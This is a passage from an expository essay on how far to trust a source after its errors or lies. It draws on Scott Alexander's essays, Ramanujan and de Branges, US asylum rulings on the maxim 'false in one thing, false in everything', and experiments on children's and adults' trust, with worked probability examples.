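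Yudkowsky replied to Hanson that people still defer too much to authority where they can partly judge the arguments, and that they should rely on arguments wherever they can. A much later commenter disagreed, writing that popular cranks do well in debates because their audiences wrongly think they can follow the technical points, and that one bad step can invalidate an argument that otherwise looks fine. The experiments on easy wording support the commenter, since lay readers of the easy texts became more confident in their own judgement. Yudkowsky made an exception for global warming. He wrote that so many observations bear on it that people who try to weigh the evidence themselves will do even worse than people who try to decide which authority to trust.

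### When it is fair to attack the speaker

Dismissing a source can be reasonable when the only evidence is that person's word. If the host says "Trust me, this tablet works", it is fair to bring up the throat spray. Logic textbooks warn against the *ad hominem*, an attack on the person instead of the argument. One reader of the economics site Econlib (2014) took this to mean that dismissing a person or a source is always an error in logic, which is too strict.

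If he reads out the results of a trial instead, the throat spray has no bearing on those results, though it is a reason to ask whether he left out other trials. A sponsorship deal is a better reason. His rudeness to guests is irrelevant in either case. Even a fair attack on his credibility normally shows only that his word doesn't support the tablet, not that the tablet fails.

In *Critic contributions are logically irrelevant* (2025), Zack M. Davis argues that the value of a blog comment doesn't depend on who wrote it. A commenter had pointed out a mathematical mistake in one of Davis's posts. Davis says the correction would have been just as good from someone who had never been to school, or from a program that printed random characters and happened to produce the right words. A commenter's record matters only when readers are unsure what the comment is worth, and then it can help them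 guess.

Several people replied that readers are nearly always unsure. One noted that a correction from a known mathematician is more useful than the same correction from a stranger, because readers who can't do the mathematics can act on it immediately. Others stressed that criticism is quick to write, often wrong, and takes effort to evaluate, so readers need some sign that a critic is worth answering. These replies are compatible with what Davis says about a comment of known value. A reader can use the author's record to decide whether to start checking, then ignore it if she manages to check everything.

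In *Crazy New Ideas*, the essayist and start-up investor Paul Graham (2021) calls dismissing an idea because of who proposed it the "lowest form of all". Yet his own advice depends on who proposed the idea. Graham would be very reluctant to say that a preposterous idea will never work if it comes from a reasonable person with deep knowledge of the field, because such people know how it sounds and must have some reason to suggest it anyway. He takes the same idea from an average person as a sign of incompetence. He doesn't claim that the principle extends much beyond mathematics, engineering and the hard sciences.

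### "Rule Thinkers In, Not Out"

The best-known defence of reading unreliable people for their ideas is Scott Alexander's blog post *Rule Thinkers In, Not Out* (2019). He imagines a box that produces scientific hypotheses at the press of a button, half of them false and half as important as relativity. Scientists would have to test about two hypotheses for each discovery, but the box would still be the most valuable object in the world. Alexander guesses that this would be true even if only one in a hundred were right.

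Alexander says that original thinkers produce both excellent and terrible ideas. His examples are Isaac Newton, who found the law of gravity but spent half his time looking for codes in the Bible, and the chemist Linus Pauling, who thought that vitamin C cured everything. He thinks the successes and failures have the same cause, since someone who notices patterns that everyone else has missed will also see patterns that aren't there. He therefore recommends "positive selection", which means reading a thinker who has had one excellent idea, over "negative selection", which means ruling a thinker out for one terrible idea.

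In terms of the break-even formula, he assumes that a useful idea is enormously valuable, that checking takes little effort, and that false ideas do little harm. His readers questioned all three assumptions.

**Are good ideas scarce?** One commenter answered that "ideas are cheap and data is expensive", and another that physicists have already published a great many theories, each of which would cost billions to test. These answers don't quite refute the claim that good ideas are scarce, because excellent ideas can be rare even when plausible ones are plentiful, and nobody knows which are which before the tests. But they do mean that a thinker who produces many plausible ideas hasn't necessarily supplied what was missing.

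Scarcity also depends on the reader. Alexander's example of someone people wrongly rule out is the psychologist Steven Pinker, who lost some readers' respect with his remarks on AI. Pinker helped Alexander discover *The Nurture Assumption*, a book that mattered a great deal to him, but Alexander says he now knows enough other people in that area to do without Pinker. Another commenter thought Pinker a poor example because his popular books mostly defend old ideas, and readers of such books need them to be correct more than new.

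Ideas are easier to test in some fields than in others. In 2024 a commenter compared the box to FunSearch, a system in which a language model proposes computer programs and an automatic evaluator rejects the bad ones. With a checker like that, even a very low success rate may be enough. Another commenter pointed out that the Large Hadron Collider, which physicists use to test theories about particles, cost €7.5 billion. He also believed he had spent tens of hours checking some of the work of one scholar, Robert Ellickson, looking only at points close to his own specialty, and hardly anyone will do that for every book they read.

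Two readers suggested dividing the labour as investors do. A few "angel investors" would examine strange ideas closely, and everyone else would wait to see which ones survived. For most people, Alexander's advice would then become a question about testimony again, because they would have to decide which angel investors to believe.

Alexander says that failures are easy to discard, as when physicists took up gravity and left the Bible codes alone. He adds that the best false ideas are the obviously false ones, which means that a thinker's success rate is the wrong thing to look at. If one thinker offers one excellent idea and 99 absurd ones, and another offers one excellent idea and nine that are plausible but wrong, a reader who throws out whatever is plainly absurd keeps one good idea from the first and ten ideas from the second, nine of them false. The first thinker is a better source of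 ideas for her, despite being right 1% of the time rather than 10%. A chemist's theory about vitamin C is more like one of the nine plausible ideas than like the Bible codes, which are easy to throw out.

Alexander accepts several limits. If someone has had 99 stupid ideas, a hundredth that seems good is more likely to have a flaw the reader missed. People new to a subject should read a textbook, and people who can't tell when others are wrong should stick to authors who reliably present the conventional view.

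### Anna Salamon's objections

The most influential reply was a February 2019 comment by Anna Salamon, who co-founded an organisation that teaches reasoning. She wrote that she used to make Alexander's argument often and that it overlooked two things. The first is that communities need shared vetting. Physicists, for example, build on many conclusions without re-examining them. They can do this because they share some sense of which thinkers are in good standing, and ridiculing obviously bad reasoning helps to maintain it. Alexander had mentioned something like this and called it "social engineering", which she found too dismissive of a practice that helps groups produce new knowledge.

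Salamon also argued that even a reader who only wants ideas can fall for lies and manipulation, which may disrupt the reader's thinking for a long time. A group whose members warn one another about past dishonesty will catch such tricks more easily than a reader who has to spot them alone. Salamon still thought that nobody should rule out an honest thinker for having some mistaken hypotheses.

Her distinction between honest and dishonest thinkers seems right, and the analogy with the box leaves it out. People sometimes design false claims to get past whoever is checking them, whereas the box's mistakes aren't deliberate. A lapse in integrity is therefore a better reason to stop reading someone than a lapse in expertise.

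Alexander replied that he mostly agreed. He said he had been thinking of books, and that people's filters work less well in person, where charisma counts for more. He also worried that gullible readers don't know they are gullible, so a warning would not reach the people who need it. He still thought the essay was worth having.

Salamon later changed her mind about the remedy. In November 2020 she added a note saying that she would no longer write the comment, and she explained why in a later comment. She still thought it good to protect people from misleading arguments, but only by giving them more information, not by discouraging them from listening to someone. Extra information tends to help even when the people who supply it are partly deluded. If they instead decide who may hear what, their mistakes do a lot of damage. Under her revised view thinkers still need vetting, and a group can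 do much of it by publishing what a thinker got wrong or lied about.

### "Devalue and dismiss"

Alexander writes about whole thinkers, but people also dismiss arguments after finding a single fault in them. The economist Tyler Cowen named this habit in *The “devalue and dismiss” fallacy, methodological pluralism, and DSGE models* (2014), a post on his blog Marginal Revolution. A writer makes a reasonable criticism of an argument and from then on thinks as if it did not exist. People do the same to other people and to sources. Cowen thinks they should "devalue and downgrade" instead, which for a source means giving it less weight. Dismissal is tempting because it leaves people freer to believe what they like, and clever people are especially prone to it because they can always find good criticisms.

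He applies this to DSGE models, which economists use to derive the behaviour of a whole economy from the choices of households and firms. He accepts that there are many good arguments against them, but says that they impose a useful discipline and reveal what economists still don't understand, and that an economist who drops them loses both benefits.

Bryan Caplan, another economist, replied on Econlib in a post called *The Discipline of Dismissal*. He says that most ideas and thinkers are a waste of time, but that people rarely manage to dismiss them. People tend to believe what they hear unless they make an effort to question it. They are also bad at applying general lessons to particular cases, so ideas they have rejected in principle still influence them. His example is people who accept supply and demand in general but forget about it when they discuss wages. He admits that this weakness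 can be useful, since people with terrible principles do less harm if they apply them inconsistently.

As one of Caplan's readers remarked, the two positions are compatible: people can be too quick to declare an idea worthless and still fail to act as if it were. The later experiments did not find that people automatically accept what they hear, so Caplan's psychology is somewhat shaky. But he identifies a real problem for someone who keeps listening to the host while resolving to give his word no weight. Months later, she may remember the claim that minerals help with colds and forget who made it. Switching him off avoids this, but then she won't hear his arguments either. Cowen says little about the effect of time, although he admits that downgrading is tiring because it "keeps a lot of balls in the air".

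### Ramanujan's letter

In January 1913 the Cambridge mathematician G. H. Hardy received a letter from Srinivasa Ramanujan, an accounts clerk in Madras with no university education. Ramanujan enclosed pages of theorems without proofs. He had approached other mathematicians without getting help, and he later told Hardy that in eight years he had found nobody to appreciate his method.

According to IMSc, a mathematics institute in Chennai, Hardy glanced at Ramanujan's pages, decided that he was a fraud and went off to lecture and play tennis. But Hardy kept thinking about the theorems. Only a genius could have faked them, and he began to wonder whether a fraud of genius was any likelier than an unknown mathematician of genius. He and his collaborator J. E. Littlewood sat down with the pages at about nine that evening. By IMSc's account, they had concluded before midnight that Ramanujan was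 a mathematician of genius.

In lectures excerpted on IIT Kanpur's website, Hardy described how he judged the formulas in Ramanujan's letter. He first looked for anything he recognised, and found a classical formula of Laplace's and something close to a result he had proved himself. He then proved two integrals that looked provable, with more trouble than he expected. He could not work out a few of the other formulas at all, but concluded that they must be true because "no one would have had the imagination to invent them". He also decided that Ramanujan must be honest, since great mathematicians are more common than frauds of such skill.

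Hardy checked what mathematics he could in Ramanujan's letter, inferred from it how good the writer was, and then accepted much of the rest on that basis. Ramanujan had no reputation before he sent the letter and gained one through it. Readers of an unknown author can often do the same on a smaller scale by first testing the claims they know enough to check.

The inference was good but not perfect. Hardy later listed fifteen representative formulas from the letters and reported that one was false and another misleading. The false one was among the most fruitful things Ramanujan ever wrote, because it led to their joint work on partitions, the ways of writing a number as a sum. In the letter, Ramanujan had given most prominence to a formula for the number of primes below any given number, with an error he called negligible. In his obituary, *Srinivasa Ramanujan, 1887–1920*, Hardy calls the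 early work on primes "definitely wrong" and says that many of the results were false as well as the proofs. A reader who checked the prime formula first and applied negative selection would have thrown the letter away.

Hardy admired Ramanujan's results, but in his reply of 8 February, which MacTutor's *8th February* quotes, he said he had to see proofs of some of them before he could judge them properly. He also sorted the results into those already known or easy to derive, those new but mainly curious, and those new and important. He later estimated that about two thirds of Ramanujan's best work in India was rediscovery.

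Stephen Wolfram, who founded a scientific software company, receives many bold claims from strangers, and he says in *Who Was Ramanujan?* that he tries at least to skim them, in large part because of Ramanujan. Skimming them is sensible, but Ramanujan's story doesn't show how often such letters contain anything good, because people don't tell stories about the ones that don't. Ramanujan's work was also unusually easy to judge. An expert could see quality in his formulas within hours, whereas an expert who read the podcast host's theory of colds would still have to wait for a trial to find out whether it was right.

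### De Branges's two proofs

Hardy had no record to consult, but the mathematicians who judged Louis de Branges of Purdue University did, and it was a bad one. In 1964 he had announced a theorem about spaces of functions that he could not substantiate, and he believed that his colleagues never forgave him. In 1984 he claimed to have proved the Bieberbach conjecture. It states that if a function f(z) = z + a₂z² + a₃z³ + … is defined on a disc of radius 1 and never takes the same value twice, then the size of each coefficient aₙ is at most *n*. Many mathematicians doubted him, but a team in Leningrad spent several months checking the proof and found that it was right.

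Karl Sabbagh tells this story in *The Strange Case of Louis de Branges* (London Review of Books, 2004). The doubters had good reason to doubt him, since most announced proofs of famous conjectures are wrong and this one took months to check. They would have been wrong, though, to treat his past errors as evidence about the proof after someone had read it. ThatsMaths' *De Branges's Proof of the Bieberbach Conjecture* (2021) reports that a Stanford student found a four-page proof of the conjecture in about 1990, and that a computer-assisted proof a few lines long followed in 1993. Neither existed in 1984, so a reader then had to decide whether to spend several months checking the proof on the word of a man who had been wrong before.

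In April 2004 de Branges posted a 121-page proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture that bears on how the prime numbers are distributed. Sabbagh found no evidence that any mathematician had read it. When reporters asked about it, their contacts said they could ignore it. De Branges had once before believed he had a finished proof, until someone pointed out an error. Few people check the stories that become part of a reputation, such as the claim that he emailed colleagues a new proof every September. Sabbagh doubts that one because de Branges didn't use email.

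Sabbagh suggested that mathematicians might never examine the proof because nobody liked its author, de Branges. Dislike would be a bad reason, but some sceptics had others. Brian Conrey, who directed the American Institute of Mathematics, said that the approach rested on "the wrong theory". Elwes (2008), in *Riemann Hypothesis*, notes that Xian-Jin Li, a former student of de Branges's, had co-written a paper with counterexamples to the approach. That objection applies to the argument no matter who makes it. A mathematician who knew of it could reasonably skip the 121 pages, much as an engineer can skip the details of a design for a perpetual motion machine. The number theorist Bryan Birch, reviewing Sabbagh's book on the Riemann hypothesis, wrote that de Branges's published work on the hypothesis did not justify the coverage he received. A reader of the London Review of Books replied to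 Sabbagh that de Branges had faced scepticism, not ostracism, since he had received six public research grants for this work, worth $459,279 in all.

Nearly every individual mathematician could reasonably leave the paper alone, because just learning its methods would have taken so long. The profession as a whole would have taken a greater risk by doing so, since a correct proof would have been worth far more than a few people's months. Nikolai Nikolski, who was on the team that checked the Bieberbach proof, said he would need a very large grant to assemble another such team.

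De Branges's theory could still be worth reading for someone who was sure the proof failed. Conrey called it "a very beautiful theory" and wished de Branges would market his results for what they were. De Branges feared that if someone else found an elementary proof of the Riemann hypothesis, mathematicians would study that one and overlook the ideas he had spent his life on.

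## Whether one false statement discredits the rest

De Branges believed that mathematicians never forgave him for one theorem he couldn't prove. Courts also have to decide how much a single falsehood should count, because jurors often have little to go on except what witnesses tell them. Under a literal reading of the old legal maxim *falsus in uno, falsus in omnibus* ("false in one thing, false in everything"), jurors who catch a witness in one false statement should disbelieve the rest.

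American judges apply it more narrowly. Under *Li v. Holder* (2013), a decision of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, the falsehood must be wilful, not an honest mistake, and material, meaning that it concerns something that matters to the case. The court reasoned, following a 1930 decision, that someone who makes a mistake may still be worth believing, but someone who lies under oath about an important matter has shown little regard for the oath and is probably lying elsewhere too. Even then, jurors may disbelieve the rest but don't have to.

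Whether a lie is material to the case matters because people lie for different reasons. A witness to a car crash might lie about where she was going because she was on her way to meet a lover. That lie shows she will hide something embarrassing. If she lies about the colour of the traffic light, she is willing to deceive the court about the question it has to decide, and jurors have much more reason to doubt what she says about the drivers' speed.

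### Posner's attack on the maxim

The best-known modern attack on the idea that one false statement discredits the rest is in *Kadia v. Gonzales* (2007), which Judge Richard Posner wrote for the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court in Chicago. Henry Kadia had applied for asylum, saying he had been repeatedly arrested, beaten and tortured for belonging to parties that campaigned peacefully for part of Cameroon to secede. The immigration judge who first heard the case compared his testimony with his earlier written statement, found inconsistencies and disbelieved him.

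Posner thought that the immigration judge had treated slips and exaggerations as lies. He called the maxim "discredited" and cited John Henry Wigmore, a leading scholar of evidence law, who had dismissed it as "primitive psychology". Posner wrote that anyone who has run a trial knows that witnesses fumble, misspeak and exaggerate. If each slip were a reason to disbelieve a witness entirely, few trials would reach a judgment.

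Some of the evidence against Kadia was very thin. More than four years after one arrest, he dated it 8 January 2000 in his testimony and 28 January in his statement. The immigration judge suspected him of forging a supporting affidavit because it and Kadia's own statement both contained the phrase "die heart supporter", but Posner found the same spelling of "diehard" in a Cameroonian newspaper. The immigration judge also faulted Kadia for not mentioning guards pouring burning rubber on his back, but the judge had changed the subject before Kadia could get to it.

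Posner's most important point was that the difference between an exaggerated story and a completely untrue one is "vital". The immigration judge had concluded that Kadia's story was one or the other, and thought it made no difference which. But if the police had arrested Kadia three times instead of six, and beaten him without using burning rubber, he could still have good reason to fear going back. Posner left open whether Kadia was truthful. He said that other anomalies in the evidence might have justified disbelieving him, and he sent the case back for a new hearing.

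The Ninth Circuit replied in *Li* that Posner was attacking a version of the maxim that covers innocent mistakes, while its own covers only deliberate falsehoods. The two courts' stated rules are therefore closer than Posner's language suggests, since he also thought that lies deserve different treatment from mistakes. In practice, much depends on how readily a judge may conclude that an inconsistency is a lie.

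### One mistake in a long record

A numerical example illustrates Posner's point about mistakes. Suppose that 90% of sources are careful and get 2% of their statements wrong, while the other 10% are careless and get 40% wrong. Among 1,000 sources making one statement each, the 900 careful ones make 18 false statements on average, and the 100 careless ones make 40. If a listener has checked only one statement from a source and it was false, the chance that the source is careful is therefore 18 in 58, or 31%.

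Now suppose she has checked twenty statements and found one false. A careless source would get about eight of the twenty wrong, so it would hardly ever do this well. Each false statement divides the odds that the source is careful by 20, because careless sources make false statements twenty times as often. Each true statement multiplies the odds by about 1.63, which is 98% divided by 60%. Nineteen true statements and one false one turn odds of 9 to 1 into about 5,000 to 1. The chance that the source is careful is now above 99%, up from 90% before she checked anything.

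In this example, about six true statements offset one false one. With two errors in twenty statements, the chance is still above 99%. With three it is about 83%, and with four about 13%. The listener therefore can't conclude much from a few errors until she knows how many statements they came from, and even then one more error can change the chance greatly.

Even when the only statement she has checked is false, the maxim goes too far. The chance that the source's next statement is false rises from about 6% to 28%, which is a good reason to check it, but it is still more likely to be true than false.

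People rarely have a list of twenty checked statements, and they tend to remember the errors. The listener heard about the throat spray because trials found that it did nothing, while recommendations that hold up rarely make the news. If she counts only what she remembers, she will judge the host as if he had made a single, false statement. She could check twenty of his old recommendations, but at five minutes each that would take an hour and forty minutes. The calculation also assumes that the errors are independent. An outlet that copies twenty accurate stories from a news agency has shown less care than one that reported them itself.

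### Why a lie weighs more

Careful people make mistakes fairly often, but honest people seldom tell serious lies. Suppose that 90% of sources are honest, and that honest sources lie in 0.1% of their statements and dishonest sources in 10%. If 10,000 sources make one statement each, the 9,000 honest ones tell 9 lies and the 1,000 dishonest ones tell 100. If a listener knows only that a source has told one lie, the chance that the source is honest is 9 in 109, or about 8%.

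A good record also helps a liar less than it helps someone who made a mistake:

| What the listener has checked | If the false statement was a mistake: chance that the source is careful | If it was a lie: chance that the source is honest |
|---|---|---|
| One statement, false | 31% | 8% |
| Seven statements, one false | 90% | 14% |
| Twenty statements, one false | above 99% | 40% |

In this example, dishonest sources tell the truth nine times in ten, so each true statement is only weak evidence that a source is honest. It takes about 44 true statements to offset one lie.

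These figures still don't justify "false in everything". If lies were spread evenly, someone who has told one lie would have only about a 9% chance of lying in the next statement. In fact, lies are concentrated where people have something to gain and don't expect anyone to check. A host who invents a trial result to sell a tablet will probably give the right date for the next episode, but he may well invent something about the next tablet. His lie should count heavily against statements where he has the same motive and chance of getting away with it, and much less against the rest.

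The listener also has to decide whether the false statement was a lie. Suppose she thinks a lie and a mistake equally likely. If it was a mistake, she has no new reason to doubt the host's honesty, and the chance that he is honest stays at 90%. If it was a lie, the chance is 8%. Averaging the two gives about 49%. The maxim's conclusion therefore depends mostly on whether the falsehood was wilful, which is often the hardest thing to establish.

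### Two claims from one witness

Enying Li, a Chinese citizen, asked for asylum on two grounds. She said that the Chinese authorities had forced her to have an abortion, and that police had raided a church service in her home in November 2004, held her for about ten days and hit her with an electric stick.

The immigration judge found two contradictions, both about Li's church. Li said she had applied for a passport partly because of trouble with the police over her church, but she had received it in December 2003, eleven months before the raid. She also said she had not been baptised in China because new members had to practise for six to twelve months first, but she had attended for nineteen months. The judge rejected both her church claim and her abortion claim. The Board of Immigration Appeals, which reviews immigration judges' decisions, agreed and said her lack of credibility about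 the church "taints" her account of the abortion.

The Ninth Circuit upheld this by two votes to one. Judge Carlos Bea accepted that the contradictions had nothing to do with the abortion, but said that the same person had testified about both and offered no other evidence for either. He also argued that if judges had to consider each claim separately, an applicant could make four claims, lie about three and win on the fourth because nobody had caught a contradiction in it. Bea would not apply the maxim to a claim that rests on a provable fact, such as how many children the applicant has, because her truthfulness doesn't affect such a fact.

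Judge Morgan Christen dissented, arguing that Li's passport and baptism had no bearing on whether officials had forced her to have an abortion, and that no court would now decide that question. Christen also gave reasons why truthful applicants contradict themselves and lack documents. People who flee persecution can't always collect papers on the way out, and cases in the immigration courts took 580 days on average, not counting appeals.

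If Li lied about the church, Bea's inference is fairly strong, because Li had the same motive to lie about the abortion and nobody could check either story. But the opinion's only evidence of deliberate lying is the contradictions in her testimony. The one about baptism is easy to explain innocently, since someone who becomes eligible after a year may still not have been baptised seven months later. The one about the passport is harder to explain. The court stated a rule for lies and applied it to testimony that may have been partly confused, which was Posner's objection in *Kadia*.

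The consequences of being wrong also matter. A podcast listener who wrongly disbelieves the host may miss a useful tablet, whereas an asylum seeker whom a judge wrongly disbelieves may have to go back to the people who persecuted her. That is a reason to require better evidence that she lied in one story before rejecting the other because of it. But the applicant has to prove her case, and a judge who finds the evidence evenly balanced will rule against her anyway.

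Other appeals courts have drawn the line in different places. Fleszar (2017), in *Finding Firm Ground*, an article in the Justice Department's newsletter for immigration courts, describes a list of exceptions that the appeals court in New York drew up in 2007. For that court:

- one false piece of evidence doesn't excuse a judge from weighing evidence with independent support;
- forged papers that someone used to escape persecution may actually support the claim;
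- a falsehood on a side issue may not be enough to discredit everything else;
- nor may a false statement in an airport interview, since people who are fleeing their own government may find officials threatening;
- an applicant who didn't know that a document was false hasn't lied.

In most of these cases the false statement is weak evidence that the applicant invented the persecution, so the exceptions follow from the reasoning behind the maxim.

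*Li* and *Kadia* concerned applications that came before the REAL ID Act of 2005 took effect. The Act lets an immigration judge consider any inaccuracy, even one that does not go to the heart of the claim. Fleszar reports that the appeals court in Boston has read this as permission to use the maxim and has so far upheld its use, seemingly without qualification. Posner doubted that Congress had revived the maxim, because the Act also tells judges to consider "the totality of the circumstances". On his reading, a judge could not reject otherwise persuasive testimony because of a misspelling.

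### New evidence from someone already disbelieved

An applicant who loses an immigration case can ask the appeals board to reopen it because of new facts. In the Ninth Circuit's *Shouchen Yang v. Lynch* (2016), an immigration judge had disbelieved Yang's story that officials had him beaten for organising complaints about corruption at a government-linked hotel in China. Yang then said he had become a Christian, and that Chinese authorities had threatened to send his wife to a labour camp after he tried to mail her religious literature. The board rejected these claims because the judge had earlier found him not credible.

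The Ninth Circuit said that the board couldn't use the maxim to reject Yang's new evidence. The maxim permits a fact-finder to disbelieve a witness who has lied about one thing, but such a witness sometimes tells the truth about another. Only someone with the power to judge credibility can decide whether that has happened, and the board doesn't hear witnesses. It must accept the new evidence unless it is "inherently unbelievable". The Ninth Circuit declined to follow the New York court, which allows the board to rest its decisions on the maxim. One judge dissented. She thought the board had assumed that Yang's new facts were true but found them insufficient because he had created them himself after losing his case.

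The Ninth Circuit set out the rule in more detail in *Singh v. Garland* (2024). Judge Bea, who also wrote *Li*, opened by asking, "Can lips which once lied ever utter truths?" Ranjit Singh said that members of a rival Sikh party in India beat him for changing sides. An immigration judge gave his testimony no weight because he had contradicted himself about his medical treatment, his party membership and his father. In a 2013 border interview, he said that his father had sent him to the United States. Later he said that the rival party had killed his father in 1994, and then that he had meant his grandfather every time he said "father".

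In 2021 Singh asked the board to reopen his case, saying that police and members of India's governing party had attacked his grandfather for protesting against new farming laws. The board dismissed his statement because of the earlier finding. The court ruled that the board may go on disbelieving a fact that an immigration judge has already disbelieved if the only new evidence for it is the same person's word, but that it must accept a new fact for the time being unless the fact is inherently unbelievable.

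Bea contrasted this with the case of a Jamaican applicant who had used several false names and a fraudulent passport. The board could refuse to reopen his case because he brought no new proof of his identity, and without it, evidence about what might happen to him in Jamaica didn't help. His failure to prove his identity still counted in the later proceeding, but his general lack of credibility as a witness did not.

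The court was deciding who may use the maxim and when, so neither decision shows that it is bad reasoning. An immigration judge who held a new hearing could still disbelieve Yang or Singh because of the earlier testimony. In a later case, *Rajpreet Singh v. Pamela Bondi*, the Ninth Circuit relied on the maxim again when an applicant had admitted making up parts of his original claim. The maxim is much better justified there than in *Li* because an admission shows that the falsehood was deliberate. The Ninth Circuit's *Singh v. Bondi* also repeated the other half of the 2024 rule, that evidence already found not credible is presumed not credible until something rehabilitates it.

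### What young children do

Small children face a simple version of this problem when two adults disagree about what something is called. Pasquini, Corriveau and colleagues, in *Preschoolers Monitor the Relative Accuracy of Informants* (2007), showed children films in which two women named four familiar objects, such as a ball or a shoe, one more accurately than the other. The women then gave an unfamiliar object different invented names, such as "modi" and "danu", and the experimenter asked the children which name was right.

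The first experiment had 41 children and the second had 57, all aged three or four. Guessing would give 50%.

| Accuracy of the two women | Three-year-olds who chose the more accurate woman's name | Four-year-olds who did |
|---|---|---|
| 100% and 0% (first experiment) | 67% | 88% |
| 100% and 25% (first experiment) | 68% | 80% |
| 75% and 0% (first experiment) | 50% | 80% |
| 75% and 0% (second experiment) | 55% | 69% |
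| 75% and 25% (second experiment) | 51% | 62% |

The three-year-olds preferred the better speaker only if she had never been wrong. If she had made one mistake in four, they chose roughly at random between her and a woman who had got everything wrong. Pasquini and colleagues concluded that three-year-olds trust people at first and stop after a single error, which is close to the maxim taken literally. When the experimenter asked which of these two women was not very good at answering, some of the younger children objected that both were bad at it. The four-year-olds preferred the more accurate woman in every film, so they seemed to track how often each one erred.

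The evidence about the three-year-olds does not fully support the conclusion. Children who distrusted both women would choose at random, but so would children who had lost track of who said what. When the experimenter asked directly about the women with 75% and 25% accuracy, the three-year-olds did tend to identify the more accurate one, which surprised the researchers, who could not explain it. It is also unclear whether the children took the errors for mistakes, lies or jokes, although jokes are less likely because an unpublished study found that children still preferred the accurate speaker a week later.

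The four-year-olds may also have been counting each woman's errors without noticing how many statements she had made. Each woman named the same number of objects, so counting errors and comparing error rates would have given the same answer. The researchers suggested a test with one speaker who is wrong four times out of eight and another who is wrong four times out of four. A child who counts only errors would trust them equally. An adult who remembers the host's failures and forgets his successes makes the same mistake.

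Baer, Malik and Odic later studied the size of errors in *Are children's judgments of another's accuracy linked to their metacognitive confidence judgments?* (2021). Children saw two contestants copy a shape. Neither ever got the size right, but one was consistently closer. Across four experiments with 374 children, four-year-olds picked the closer contestant as the winner 49% of the time, no better than guessing. Five-year-olds did so 62% of the time, six-year-olds 77% and seven-year-olds 88%.

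These results don't contradict the finding that four-year-olds track how often people are wrong, because here everyone was always wrong. They suggest that the ability to judge how wrong someone is develops later, at least with shapes. Adults need both skills. If the tablet shortens colds by one day, a host who says two days and a host who says it cures them overnight are both wrong, but the listener should not treat the two errors alike.

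### Losing trust and regaining it

Adults also react more strongly to a false statement than to a true one. In *Why do so few people share fake news?*, Altay, Hacquin and Mercier (2020) showed 1,040 Americans news stories from an invented outlet or from an acquaintance on Facebook. Participants read three real stories, three fake stories, three real stories followed by a fake one, or three fake stories followed by a real one. They then rated how reliable the source was and how likely they were to pay attention to it in future. The researchers combined these ratings into one trust score from 1 to 7.

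One fake story after three real ones lowered trust by 0.98 points, while one real story after three fake ones raised it by only 0.30. The result was nearly the same for outlets and for acquaintances. Each person gave only one rating, so these figures are differences between groups, not changes in individuals' trust. The story that differed from the others always came last, which may have made it stand out. Readers saw no labels while reading, so they had to judge the stories by how plausible they seemed.

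A second experiment, with 1,532 people, used political stories. The source lost about the same number of points for a fake story whether it favoured the reader's own party (0.95) or the other one (0.99). When a real story followed three fake ones, the source gained 0.48 points if the stories favoured the reader's party, but only 0.06 if they favoured the other.

Losing trust faster than one gains it can be rational, although it may look like a bias. The calculation with careful and careless sources gives the same pattern. After three true statements, the chance that a source is careful is about 98%, and one false statement cuts it to 66%. After three false statements, the chance is about 0.1%, and one true statement raises it by less than a tenth of a percentage point. A perfectly rational listener would therefore show a much bigger difference between losing and gaining trust than the people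 in the experiment did, although the two can't be compared directly because a trust score isn't a probability.

A false statement is better evidence of whether a source is careful than a true statement is, because even careless sources are right most of the time. This difference would disappear if sources came in two equally common kinds, one right 80% of the time and the other right 20% of the time. After three true or three false statements, a fourth that broke the pattern would then change the listener's estimate that the source was the more accurate kind by about 4 percentage points. Some parts of the internet may be like that, but most people's sources aren't.

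The asymmetry becomes a bias when people ignore the length of a source's record. One fake story in four is a terrible rate for a news outlet, and the people in the experiment were right to trust such an outlet less. Altay and colleagues didn't test one fake story in four hundred, which is closer to what readers of an established newspaper face. They do cite earlier research suggesting that a single mistake can ruin a reputation for trustworthiness. If people react that way to a source with hundreds of accurate reports, they are ignoring good evidence. Those who stop reading the source won't see the reports that would have restored its standing.

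The political results look more like plain bias. Both groups of readers saw a source with three fake stories and one real one, all favouring the same side, but they gave it credit for the real story mainly when that side was their own. They may have found real stories that favoured the other party less believable, but then they would have been biased in judging the stories, before they judged the source. More encouragingly, they penalised fake stories that favoured their own side as much as those that favoured the other.

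A penalty harsher than the evidence justifies can still be useful, because it affects how sources behave. In another of Altay and colleagues' experiments, 469 social media users said how much someone would have to pay them to share various fake stories. For each politically neutral story, most people wanted at least $10 to post it from their own account, and the amounts were lower when an anonymous account would post it. The payments were hypothetical, but the results fit the idea that people avoid sharing fake news partly to protect their reputations. Bea's worry about applicants who lie in three of their four claims is a similar argument.

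The same penalty gives sources a reason to hide their mistakes. If readers distrust a newspaper as much for an error it admits as for one somebody else exposes, its editors may prefer to say nothing. A reader can avoid encouraging this by treating a prompt correction as evidence that the error was honest, since people who lie seldom admit it unprompted. If the podcast host had opened an episode by telling his audience that the throat spray had failed its trials, the listener would have had good reason to count the false statement as one mistake in a long record.

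## Trusting a source on some matters and not others

A source's reliability, measured by the likelihood ratio, can vary a great deal from one kind of statement to another. Suppose the podcast host nearly always names the right guest for next week. When he recommends a remedy that nobody pays him to mention, his ratio might be 2, and when the manufacturer sponsors the episode, it is 1. If the listener gave him a single average score for reliability, she would doubt him too much about the guest and too little about the sponsored remedy.

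How far to trust a source on a particular matter depends on how much it knows about the subject, how easily other people could show that its statement is false, and what it stands to gain from the statement. One of these can be a reason for trust while another is a reason for doubt. A drug company's chemists know its new drug better than anyone and have the most reason to exaggerate its benefits, but a patient can safely believe them about how many milligrams are in each pill, because any rival with a laboratory could measure it.

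Wikipedia's volunteer editors have to agree on which sources an article may cite, and they record their decisions on a page called *Reliable sources/Perennial sources*. There they say that a well-established news organisation is normally reliable on politics but not on philosophy. They may also set aside a good source's opinion pieces or exceptional claims. *Perennial sources list*, an encyclopedia article about that page, describes their argument over Fox News, the American conservative channel. In 2010 they decided that it was politically biased but generally reliable. In July 2020, after debates that ran to hundreds of thousands of words, they stopped treating it as generally reliable on politics and science.

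### What a false statement would cost

Scott Alexander's *Bounded Distrust* (2022) is about how to use a source you know to be biased. He imagines a liberal who, like him, doesn't trust Fox News, waiting for a plane in front of an airport television. Fox reports that someone has shot twenty people in Yankee Stadium and shows live footage of a screaming crowd. Alexander would believe it. He would also believe Fox if it then showed a police press conference announcing the arrest of a Saudi immigrant. That story might suit Fox's politics, but even its worst enemies don't accuse it of faking police press conferences.

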